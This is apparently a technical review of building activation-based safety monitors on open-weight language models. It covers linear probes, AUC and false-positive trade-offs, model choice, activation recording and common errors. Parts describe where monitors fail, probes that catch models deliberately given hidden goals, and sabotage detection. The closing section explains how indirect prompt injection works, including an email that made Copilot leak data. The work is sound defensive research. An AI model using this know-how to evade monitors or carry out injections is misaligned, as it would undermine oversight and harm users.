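# Open-weight language models as testbeds for activation-based safety monitors

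## What open weights let a researcher read

An activation-based safety monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. It raises an alarm when they resemble activations that accompany dangerous content, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an instruction hidden in a web page. Building a monitor therefore requires access to the model's activations. Researchers have this access with an open-weight model because anyone can download its trained parameters, the weights, and run it on their own hardware, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which returns text but no internal states. For this reason, researchers have built most published monitors on open-weight models such as Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B (the figures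 count parameters in billions), and it is not obvious how well the results apply to closed models.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in the usual kind, which produces text one piece at a time. Software first splits a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. The number of entries in each vector is the model's hidden width, for example 4,096. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the sentence is about France or venture finance.

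The layers then change it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, layer *l* computes for every token:

x_mid = x_(l−1) + attention(x_(l−1) of this token and all earlier ones)

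x_l = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, so what an early layer adds remains in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The individual entries of the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the model's matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A researcher therefore has little reason to look for danger in any single entry, and better reason to look for a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of all the entries.

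After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. "Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Gaperon, a Llama-type model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and it is why many monitors read only that position. The layers of such a model produce 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each token. A researcher with the weights can read all of them, while a user of a text service sees only the generated text.

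### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The linear probe is the simplest sort. It takes one activation vector x and computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of x, and w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The number b is added to that total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose x had two entries instead of 4,096, with x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·x + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p = sigmoid(1.5), which is about 0.82.

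To train the probe, a researcher collects texts labeled y = 1 if dangerous and y = 0 if harmless, runs them through the model and saves x for each. The penalty is −log p for a dangerous text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Training lowers the total penalty by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of (p − y)x from w and the same multiple of (p − y) from b. If the example above was dangerous, one step with a multiple of 1 changes w to about (1.86, 0.32) and b to −0.82, which raises p to 0.93.

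Training changes only the probe's parameters, w and b. The model stays frozen, so its activations cannot adapt to make the probe's task easier, and whatever the probe picks up was already present. Alain and Bengio (2016) note two practical advantages in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The training problem is convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. The model also has to run only once per text, since the researcher can save the activations and reuse them. With one image-recognition network, Alain and Bengio processed about 100 examples a second when running the network and 6,000 when reading saved activations from disk.

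### Thresholds and errors

A probe outputs a score. It becomes an activation monitor when somebody picks a threshold and treats every score above it as an alarm. Here are ten invented texts, five dangerous and five harmless, with the threshold at 0.5:

| Score | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | dangerous | caught |
| 0.90 | dangerous | caught |
| 0.80 | dangerous | caught |
| 0.70 | harmless | false alarm |
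| 0.55 | dangerous | caught |
| 0.40 | harmless | passed |
| 0.30 | dangerous | missed |
| 0.20 | harmless | passed |
| 0.10 | harmless | passed |
| 0.05 | harmless | passed |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, here one in five, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous texts that it misses, also 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the monitor then misses two in five dangerous texts. At a threshold of 0.25, it catches every dangerous text but flags two harmless ones.

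AUC measures how well the scores rank dangerous texts above harmless ones, without using a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one dangerous and one harmless text in which the dangerous text scores higher. Here that is 22 of 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. In the other three pairs, the dangerous text at 0.55 scores below the harmless text at 0.70, and the dangerous text at 0.30 scores below the harmless texts at 0.70 and 0.40. A random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

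A monitor with a high AUC can still be poor in practice, because most real traffic is harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms, and few operators could tolerate a much higher rate if each alarm blocked a user. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations that might lead to serious harm. Their preferred design averaged an AUC above 0.95 on development data, but at a 1% false positive rate on the test data, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases.

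The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are used to measure it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports that a probe on the same 70-billion-parameter model caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. The task was different, and so were the harmless texts. The 1% was measured on chat unrelated to deception, which a probe is probably less likely to flag than an honest answer in a situation that invites lying.

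### From diagnosis to monitoring

Alain and Bengio attached the first probes to image classifiers, not language models, and their work did not concern safety. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe after the first block misclassified 94% of test images and one after the last block 31%, with almost steady improvement in between. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Their explanation is that layers make the existing information easier to use, which is what a linear probe measures. For example, a raw file dump of a lion photograph contains everything that the displayed photograph does, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the displayed photograph.

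Researchers later applied the method to language models and to more abstract properties. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a representation of truth by searching for one that satisfies logical consistency, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden layers to judge whether a statement was true. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) then organised this type of work into a programme, mostly using the open LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models, and applied it to properties including honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking. Its basic procedure needs few or no labels. A researcher feeds the model pairs of texts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, records the activations at the last token, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The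 score for a new activation is its dot product with that direction.

An accurate probe shows that a direction correlates with a concept, but the model might not use that direction. To test for a causal role, researchers add the direction to the activations or subtract it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Deleting the direction tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it after deletion tests whether it is sufficient. By 2025, the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* treated reading and control as the two standard steps of an established field. For control, a researcher must be able to change the activations during the computation as well as read them.

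### Three kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrow a scale from software testing. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system.

| Access | What the researcher receives | What it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
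| Text service | generated text | testing prompts, searching for harmful outputs, classifying text | every internal number |
| Text service with token probabilities | text, plus probabilities for possible next tokens | all of that, plus measuring how far the model leans towards "yes" over "no", and using the probabilities to guide attacks | activations, gradients, weights |
| Downloaded weights | the complete model | all of that, plus reading and altering any layer, and retraining | training data and methods, unless the developer publishes them |

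The access described in the middle row is more useful than it may seem. *aletheia retrospective*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a July 2026 lie-detection contest in which one track allowed full use of the suspect model's internals. EleutherAI did well in that track with a method that relied mainly on a text-reading judge and on the suspect model's relative preference for "no" over "yes" when asked whether its own reply had been honest. The method used an activation probe only for certain transcripts. A service that returned token probabilities could have supplied the "yes" or "no" signal.

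Still, the last row contains most of what monitor research depends on. A researcher with the weights can record every layer and find out which works best, while a service would expose at most the layers its developer chose. Because the downloaded file does not change, another group can repeat the experiment on the identical model years later, whereas a developer can replace or withdraw a closed model at any time. The researcher can also run the interference tests that separate cause from correlation, and can retrain the model, for instance to give it a known bad habit, to create a test case where the right answer is certain. Publishing the recorded activations lets people without the hardware train rival monitors on the same data.

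EleutherAI credits open weights with making it possible for the wider research community to work on lie detection. Casper and colleagues proposed an intermediate arrangement for auditors, which they call de facto white-box access, in which the developer runs an outsider's analysis on the model without sharing the weights. In principle, this would also work for monitor research.

### Activations or text

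The most obvious reason to monitor activations instead of handing the conversation to another classifier is that it takes less computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model already computes its activations to answer, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, while a second language model of similar ability could double the total. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry vector needs 4,096 multiplications per token, whereas a text monitor with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion, about two million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues likewise put the saving at six orders of magnitude.

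Activations may also hold information that the output omits. They depend on both the text and the weights, whereas a text classifier receives only the text, so it cannot detect what training has put into the weights unless the model writes it down. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with two models that had been deliberately given hidden goals. Both models denied having one particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text gave no basis for telling the lie from the honest denial, yet a probe on the activations separated them with an AUC of 0.995. The probe seems to have detected more than a difference in how the two models were trained, because it had learned from other conversations, in which the context itself exposes the falsehood, and because probes in a related test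 distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997.

Evidence from ordinary models is weaker. Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model picked the right answer 30% of the time on the standard scoring, and a direction in its activations picked it up to 70% of the time. That sounds like a large store of unspoken knowledge. However, a prompt that simply asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was reached 59%, so most of the gap was available in words to anyone who asked differently. (For the 7-billion-parameter version the same prompt barely helped, while the activations still gave a large gain.)

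Neither probes nor text monitors win consistently in direct comparisons, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge in reviewing earlier work. Their own probes beat the strongest text monitors at spotting sabotage by AI agents, with an AUC of 0.987 against 0.977 on one benchmark, although those monitors could not read the agent's reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues' 43% compares with 55% for the best text-based monitor. In the 2026 contest, text-only methods did better than EleutherAI had expected, and all five linear probes it tested scored honest replies significantly higher than lies, the reverse of what they should do, on at least one unfamiliar dataset each. Many of the contest's lies were factual claims that a judge could check from general knowledge, which favours text. Even so, it seems safer to use probes as a first filter that takes little compute than as a replacement for text monitors.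 McKenzie and colleagues found that sending only a probe's uncertain cases to a language model worked better than using either alone with the same compute.

A monitor that reads only text can be used with more models than a probe can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, counts it as a strength of black-box methods that they do not depend on a system's internals. The same text classifier can monitor both Llama and a closed model. Most customers can use only text-based methods; *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which proposes a text-only monitor for AI agents, points out that users of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini have no access to the weights. A probe's w is a direction in one model's activation space, and Duan (2026) observes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that this ties it to the geometry of a specific checkpoint, meaning one saved version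 of the weights. Another model may have activation vectors of a different length, so the formula cannot be computed. Where the lengths match, the probe's 4,096 weights would generally measure something else.

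## Choosing the models and recording their activations

A probe is tied to one model, so a monitor project begins with choosing that model. Much of the published evidence comes from models that Mistral AI, Meta and Microsoft released in 2023 and 2024. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) recorded activations from six of these models to study task drift, in which a model departs from the user's task because of instructions hidden in outside text. The study was run mainly at Microsoft. The table covers five of the six models. The sixth, Llama-3 70B, has 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192.

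| | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3 mini | Phi-3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mistral AI | Meta | Mistral AI | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Release | September 2023 | April 2024 | December 2023 | April 2024 | May 2024 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| Hidden width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| Total parameters | 7.2 billion | 8.0 billion | 46.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 14 billion |
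| Active parameters | 7.2 billion | 8.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.8 billion | 14 billion |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,256 | 32,000 | 32,064 | 32,064 |
| Context length in tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 4,096 (long version: 128,000) | 4,096 (long version: 128,000) |
| Training text | undisclosed | over 15 trillion tokens from public sources | multilingual web text, amount undisclosed | 3.3 trillion tokens, filtered web and synthetic | 4.8 trillion tokens, filtered web and synthetic |
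| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Meta Llama 3 Community License | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT |

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) lists the dimensions of that model, and the other columns follow the developers' model cards and technical reports. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a single token. Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and the two Phi-3 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only two of eight parallel sub-networks, called experts.

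The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone modify the weights and publish the result. Meta's licence also allows this but adds conditions. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and nobody may use the model's output to improve a language model outside the Llama 3 family. Developers have built many new models by modifying these ones. Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr-7B Alpha from Mistral 7B, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers can use a derived model like this to check whether a probe still works after further training.

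### What each model adds to a comparison

Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B have the same number of layers, and their layers have the same dimensions. The dimensions that Jiang and colleagues list imply about 218 million parameters per layer. Llama-3 8B has about 0.8 billion more parameters in total, almost all because its larger vocabulary needs longer tables of token vectors at the input and output ((128,256 − 32,000) × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 0.79 billion). Depth and width therefore cannot explain why a monitor behaves differently on the two models. In the Microsoft study, for example, a linear probe on the last layer had an AUC of 0.999 on Mistral and 0.972 on Llama-3. The cause could be the training text, the vocabulary or the later training that turned each model into a chat assistant, and the comparison does not separate these.

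The later training differed a great deal. Jiang and colleagues trained the chat version of Mistral 7B only on public instruction datasets and call it a simple and preliminary demonstration. Meta reports using more than 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama-3. This difference could matter for a monitor that flags harmful requests, because the probe may partly detect the model's tendency to refuse. That tendency can vary widely between models. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine computer command. With safety instructions in the prompt, Llama 2 13B refused and Mistral 7B explained the command. Without those instructions, both answered correctly.

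Mixtral adds experts to a Mistral-like design. It has 46.7 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because the eight experts in each layer share one attention block. Its residual-stream vector has 4,096 entries, as in Mistral 7B, and the same recording code works on both. Mixtral is only mildly sparse for a mixture-of-experts model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that it uses a 0.25 share of its experts for each token, compared with about 0.06 for the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B.

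Phi-3 is useful because Microsoft trained it on an unusual mix of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, meaning text written by other language models. If a monitor also works on Phi-3, its success probably does not depend on the model's training on large amounts of ordinary web text. Phi-3 mini is small enough to run on modest hardware, and researchers can use Phi-3 medium to test a larger model trained in the same way.

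The exact version of a model matters as much as its family. In the first Mistral 7B, a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens in the layer below. Information from further back can move up to 4,096 positions with each layer, so in theory it can cross about 131,000 tokens by the last layer. In an 8,000-token prompt, the first layer's output at the last position contains nothing from roughly the first half of the prompt, so a probe on that output would miss an instruction hidden there. Mistral AI removed this limit in its second chat version and extended the context to 32,000 tokens, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024). A paper that names its model only as "Mistral 7B" therefore omits a detail needed to replicate its results.

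### Criteria for choosing

A result from one model may reflect a quirk of its vocabulary, prompt format or training. Testing several families makes this less likely, especially when they differ in the ways described above. Even then, agreement across the six models is weaker evidence than six independent experiments, because Mistral AI made both Mistral and Mixtral, Phi-3 mini shares its block structure and tokenizer with Llama 2, and all the developers trained on much of the same web data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found similar trends in five newer families but had to fit new constants for each, so numbers from one family do not apply to another.

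The model also has to be capable of the behaviour that the monitor should detect. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention instructions written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Such an instruction threatens only a model that can decode it. A small model may therefore show no sign of an attack that would succeed against a larger one, so a researcher could not use the small model to test whether the monitor would catch that attack.

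Developers usually publish a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat version with further training. A deployed monitor runs on the chat version, so that is normally the one to record. The choice also affects probe error, defined as 1 minus the AUC. Wu and Wei probed both versions of seven Qwen2.5 models for whether a statement was true. With 100,000 labelled examples, the error on the chat versions was 0.60 to 0.87 times the error on the base models. Base models remain useful for studying the effect of model size, because later training can differ between models in the same family.

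A model family with many sizes, or with published intermediate checkpoints, allows experiments that a single model does not. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. This allowed Wu and Wei to probe twelve such checkpoints of OLMo-3 and track how probe error changed during training. Nobody outside Meta or Mistral AI can do the same for Llama-3 8B or Mistral 7B.

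### The open models of 2026

By the standards of October 2026, the models in the first table are old. They still have a practical advantage, since earlier results and saved activations exist for comparison, but a new monitor paper that used only these would say little about current systems. Wu and Wei, who work at the University of Washington and Anthropic, probed 59 models for their paper. Their main results use 20 dense base models from five families, and they also tested five mixture-of-experts models:

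| Family | Developer | Dense base models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | none |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | 35B total, 3B active |
| Gemma-4 | Google | E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | 26B total, 4B active |
| Ministral-3 | Mistral AI | 3B, 8B, 14B | none |
| OLMo-3 | Allen Institute for AI | 7B, 32B | none |
| Kimi-Linear | Moonshot AI | none | 48B total, 3B active |
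| Nemotron-3 Nano and Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | none | 30B total, 3B active (each) |

The remaining 34 were the twelve OLMo-3 checkpoints, sixteen models with post-training and six dense models from older or less common families. Wu and Wei describe their five dense families as the major open families that still offer dense base models in several sizes. Only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 come in four or more sizes. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and its use in a 2026 paper shows how much researchers depend on what developers choose to release.

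Developers have mostly moved to mixtures of experts for their largest models, and Herbst and colleagues call the design the dominant choice for scaling. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion, with 32 billion active. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are also mixtures of experts, with 21 and 117 billion parameters in total. The gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma models are attractive testbeds because their developers also run closed models, such as Google's Gemini.

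The largest of these are hard to study. A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters at a time but must keep them all in memory, because any token may be routed to any expert. DeepSeek released V3 at one byte per parameter, so the weights alone take 671 GB, which requires nine graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each. The largest mixture-of-experts model in Wu and Wei's study had 48 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many as V3. Published monitor research therefore still tends to use models much smaller than the strongest open ones.

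### From text to saved vectors

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. They publish this format as a chat template, together with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Each model family has its own template, and the researcher should apply the matching one, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because real traffic will arrive in that form.

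The template also determines which token comes last. In Wu and Wei's recordings from Qwen2.5, the last token was the line break after the header that opens the assistant's turn. This token is the same in every prompt, so it always starts with the same vector, and any differences between prompts at this position must come from attention to earlier tokens.

Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped each input in a request to list the tasks that the model was about to carry out. They read the activations at the last token of this longer prompt because they expected the request to make the model's current instructions more prominent. The wrapper may not be necessary. In a test on Mistral 7B without it, linear probes on four layers from layer 7 onward still had an AUC of at least 0.995, although a more elaborate type of probe became much less accurate on some layers. Without the wrapper, the monitor can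 read activations that the model already computes to answer, whereas the wrapper requires extra passes over the text.

#### Which tokens

Recording activations at only the last prompt token suits a monitor that should raise an alarm before the model answers. It takes the least storage and needs few labels. Wu and Wei compared it with a probe that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The last token alone was better with 100 labelled examples, but with 10,000 the learned weights raised the AUC by 0.025 to 0.046. A researcher with many labels may therefore want to record more positions, which in this case would take up to 64 times the storage.

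Recording every token makes sense when the danger could be anywhere in a long document, or when the monitor has to locate it. Response tokens suit dangers in the answer itself, such as a lie. The researcher can record their activations after generation, in a single pass over the finished conversation. Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, this pass yields the same activations as generation, apart from small rounding differences, and it is much faster than generating the answer token by token. The tokens must be identical, though, and tokenizing the saved text again can change them, so saving the token IDs is safer than saving only the text.

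#### Which layers

Nobody can tell in advance which layer will work best. On Wu and Wei's true-or-false task, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, for example layer 19 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 64 of 80 in the 72B model. Using the last layer instead of the best one lowered AUC by 0.018 to 0.085.

This does not hold in every study. In the Microsoft study, the best probes on Llama-3 70B were at roughly 20% and 40% of depth, both with an AUC of 0.994. The AUC was 0.963 at 70% and 0.937 at 80%. The two studies differed in model, task and use of activation differences, so it is hard to say which of these changed the best layer. For a first experiment, recording all layers at one position is the safe option. If storage is limited, a spread of depths is a reasonable compromise. Wu and Wei's last-token probes used 40%, 60%, 70%,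 80% and 100% of depth for most models and eight depths for Gemma-4.

#### Capturing and checking

Researchers usually capture activations with a hook, a short function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's output, which has one vector per token for every prompt in the batch, and copies the vectors at the chosen positions to main memory. The computation then continues unchanged. The researcher turns off gradient tracking, which training requires, and writes the copies to disk in batches.

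Each saved vector needs a record of where it came from: the text's identifier and label, the token numbers, the position, the layer, the model version, the template and the numerical precision. Without these, a later user cannot tell whether a new recording is comparable. Four checks then catch most misalignments between vectors and texts:

- Print the token at the recorded position for a few dozen prompts. With a correct template, it should be the same marker in all of them.
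- Record a few prompts again, one at a time, and compare the result with the vectors from the large batches. They should agree except for rounding.
- Take the last layer's output, apply the model's final rescaling and output matrix, and see whether the highest-scoring token matches the model's actual prediction.
- For activation deltas, which subtract the activations before the outside text from those after it, confirm that both readings carry the same identifier. A mismatched pair gives the difference between two unrelated tasks, so even harmless texts show large deltas.

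### Tools

The most common starting point is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs nearly all open-weight models. One setting makes it return every layer's output for every token. That is convenient for small tests but wasteful for large ones: a batch of 32 prompts with 1,000 tokens each would hold about 8.4 GB of activations for Mistral 7B, most of which a last-token probe never uses. PyTorch hooks avoid this by copying only the chosen vectors. (PyTorch is the general-purpose software on which the library runs.)

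TransformerLens uses the same names for internal points across many models, so the same code can read activations from Mistral and Llama. By default, it may rearrange a model's weights in ways that preserve the output but change some internal values, so a probe trained on activations from TransformerLens should also be run on activations from TransformerLens. NNsight works with the original model code. It can also send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility that hosts large open models and returns the requested activations. This helps researchers who cannot run such models themselves.

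For people who want to skip the recording stage, Abdelnabi and colleagues published their dataset, raw activations and probes as a toolkit called TaskTracker.

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang process many requests together and are typically much faster than the Transformers library. They are designed to return text, and several of the methods that make them fast interfere with recording activations. Both can replay a stored sequence of GPU operations without running the surrounding Python code, so an ordinary hook never fires. They may also reuse earlier results when two prompts begin with the same words, which leaves the shared tokens' activations out of the second recording. A researcher can turn both features off, but this slows the program down.

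SGLang can return the last layer's activations along with the generated text, and vLLM can return them when it runs a model as an embedding model, which produces vectors instead of text. Probes tend to work better on intermediate layers, but those activations take more effort to extract. NNsight can run a model through vLLM while still giving access to its layers. vLLM itself can pass activations from selected intermediate layers to the small draft models that some operators use to speed up generation, and an extraction tool can use the same mechanism to collect them. These programs change often, so it makes sense to compare a few hundred vectors with the Transformers library's output before starting a long run.

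### Storage and hardware

Storing the activations from every layer for one token position in Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B or Mixtral takes 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB (32 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer × 2 bytes per number). The table repeats this calculation for other choices, including a 72-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

| Recording | Per text | A million texts |
|---|---|---|
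| Mistral 7B, last token, all layers | 0.26 MB | 262 GB |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens, one layer | 8.2 MB | 8.2 TB |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens, all layers | 262 MB | 262 TB |
| Qwen2.5-72B, last token, five layers | 0.08 MB | 82 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B, last token, all layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |

The last-token activations of a million texts fit on an ordinary disk, but activations from every token and layer soon take up more space than most research groups have. Wu and Wei also trained a probe on all layers at every token, with texts cut at 512 tokens. For the 72B model, each 512-token text produces 671 MB of activations, so a million would take up 671 TB. At that scale, it is more practical to train the probe while the model runs and discard the activations after each step, but then every change to the probe requires running the model again.

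Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded activations only at the last token, at all layers. Their training set contained 418,110 clean texts and the same number with an injected instruction. They ran Mistral 7B at full precision (4 bytes per number), so storing its activations for these texts at that precision would take about 438 GB, not counting the separate activations for the user's task alone. The next table lists their hardware, and its last column gives the calculated size of the weights alone.

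| Model | Precision | GPUs | GPU memory | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | half | 2 V100 | 32 GB | 8 GB |
| Mistral 7B | full | 1 A100 | 80 GB | 29 GB |
| Llama-3 8B | full | 1 A100 | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Phi-3 14B | half | 2 A100 | 160 GB | 28 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | half | 4 A100 | 320 GB | 93 GB |
| Llama-3 70B | half | 4 A100 | 320 GB | 141 GB |

Recording the whole dataset took between 36 and 96 hours for each model. Mixtral ran on four GPUs, so it needed 144 to 384 GPU-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the upper figure would cost $768, which a university group could afford. Several of the models would have fitted on fewer GPUs, but the extra memory allows larger batches. Training the probes was quicker than recording, and even the more elaborate probe took only about 12 hours on one A100. The researchers thought the activations were worth publishing because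 recording them takes so long. For the same reason, it is worth testing the recording code on a small sample before the full run.

### Common errors

With most recording mistakes, the program still runs and produces vectors of the right size. A probe trained on those vectors may even look accurate.

| Error | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing template | The input has a different format from the one in the model's training | The model continues the user's message instead of answering it, or the last token differs between prompts |
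| Doubled start marker | The template and the tokenizer each add the marker that opens a text | The first two token numbers are identical |
| Padding token read as the last token | The software fills short prompts in a batch with meaningless tokens, and the code reads one of those | A prompt's vector changes when other prompts share its batch, and scores follow length |
| Layer index off by one | Training and monitoring use neighbouring layers | Scores shift and the threshold no longer gives the expected false positive rate |
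| First prompt taken for the whole batch | The code expects a different output structure from the one the library version returns | Different texts have identical vectors, or the saved array has too few dimensions |
| Mixed precision | Training and monitoring round the numbers differently | Cases near the threshold change sides, or infinite values appear |

The padding error is the most misleading, because it can raise the measured accuracy. An injected instruction makes a text longer, and in a batch padded on the right, longer texts have less padding after them. A probe that reads the vector at the final position could therefore tell poisoned texts from clean ones by length alone, and fail on a long, harmless document. Padding on the left, with the model set to ignore the padding, puts the last real token at the end of every row. Length can still reveal the label when the padding is correct,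 so Abdelnabi and colleagues added longer texts from another dataset to their tests.

A wrong template can also go unnoticed in lab tests, because the training and test texts share the mistake and the AUC may stay high. The AUC only falls when the monitor is used on real conversations in the right format.

Layer numbering differs between tools. For a 32-layer model, the Transformers library returns 33 sets of vectors. Set 0 contains the token vectors before the first layer, so the first layer's output is set 1, while a hook on the first layer is usually numbered 0. The last set also normally includes the model's final rescaling, which a hook on the last layer does not. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers are often similar. A probe applied one layer too early or too late may therefore still work fairly well, which makes the mistake hard to spot from accuracy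 alone.

A probe on the final template marker can show whether "layer 0" means the input to the first layer or its output. Before the first layer, this marker has the same vector in every prompt, so a probe there must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. In the Microsoft study, probes on "layer 0" had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.83, so the study's layer 0 must be the output of the first layer.

Precision matters most for activation deltas. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Wu and Wei used for their all-layer probe, covers a very wide range but keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 100, it can represent 100 and 100.5 but nothing in between. If an entry changes from 100.0 to 100.2 after the model reads a web page, both values are stored as 100 and the difference is lost. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has steps of about 0.06 at that size, but it cannot hold values above 65,504,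 and some models have a few activations large enough to cause trouble. Full 32-bit precision avoids both problems but doubles the storage.

Converting activations saved at half precision to 32 bits does not restore the lost digits, so the researcher has to choose the precision before running the model. The deployed monitor should use the same precision. Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B at full precision and the other four models at half. Differences of a few thousandths of AUC between those models could come partly from rounding, although the near-perfect scores at both settings suggest that the effect on their task was small.

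## Training a monitor and testing what it has learned

Training a linear probe on saved activations is quick, but finding out what it has learned takes much longer, because a classifier will use any difference that separates its training examples, including differences unrelated to danger. The TaskTracker study by Abdelnabi and colleagues is a useful example. Their probes were nearly perfect on the main test, and they checked several innocent explanations for this, but they still could not say what the probes detect.

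### Instructions hidden in documents

Many applications give a language model text written by third parties, such as web pages, emails and files. An attacker can put an instruction in that text to try to make the model follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the request and the document as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, mention a case in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything.

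Abdelnabi and colleagues treat the user's request, which they call the primary task, as trusted and the document as untrusted. A clean document contains only information, while a poisoned one also contains an injected task, which consists of a payload (the instruction itself) and usually a trigger (a sentence that urges the model to obey it). Their definition of task drift includes harmless cases, such as a web page getting the model to answer a trivia question that the user never asked, because the model has still treated data as instructions. This simplifies monitoring, since the monitor does not have to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones.

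### Building the examples

The researchers assembled more than 500,000 examples from existing text collections. Each example pairs a primary task with a document. To make the poisoned half, they inserted an injected task at the beginning, middle or end of the document.
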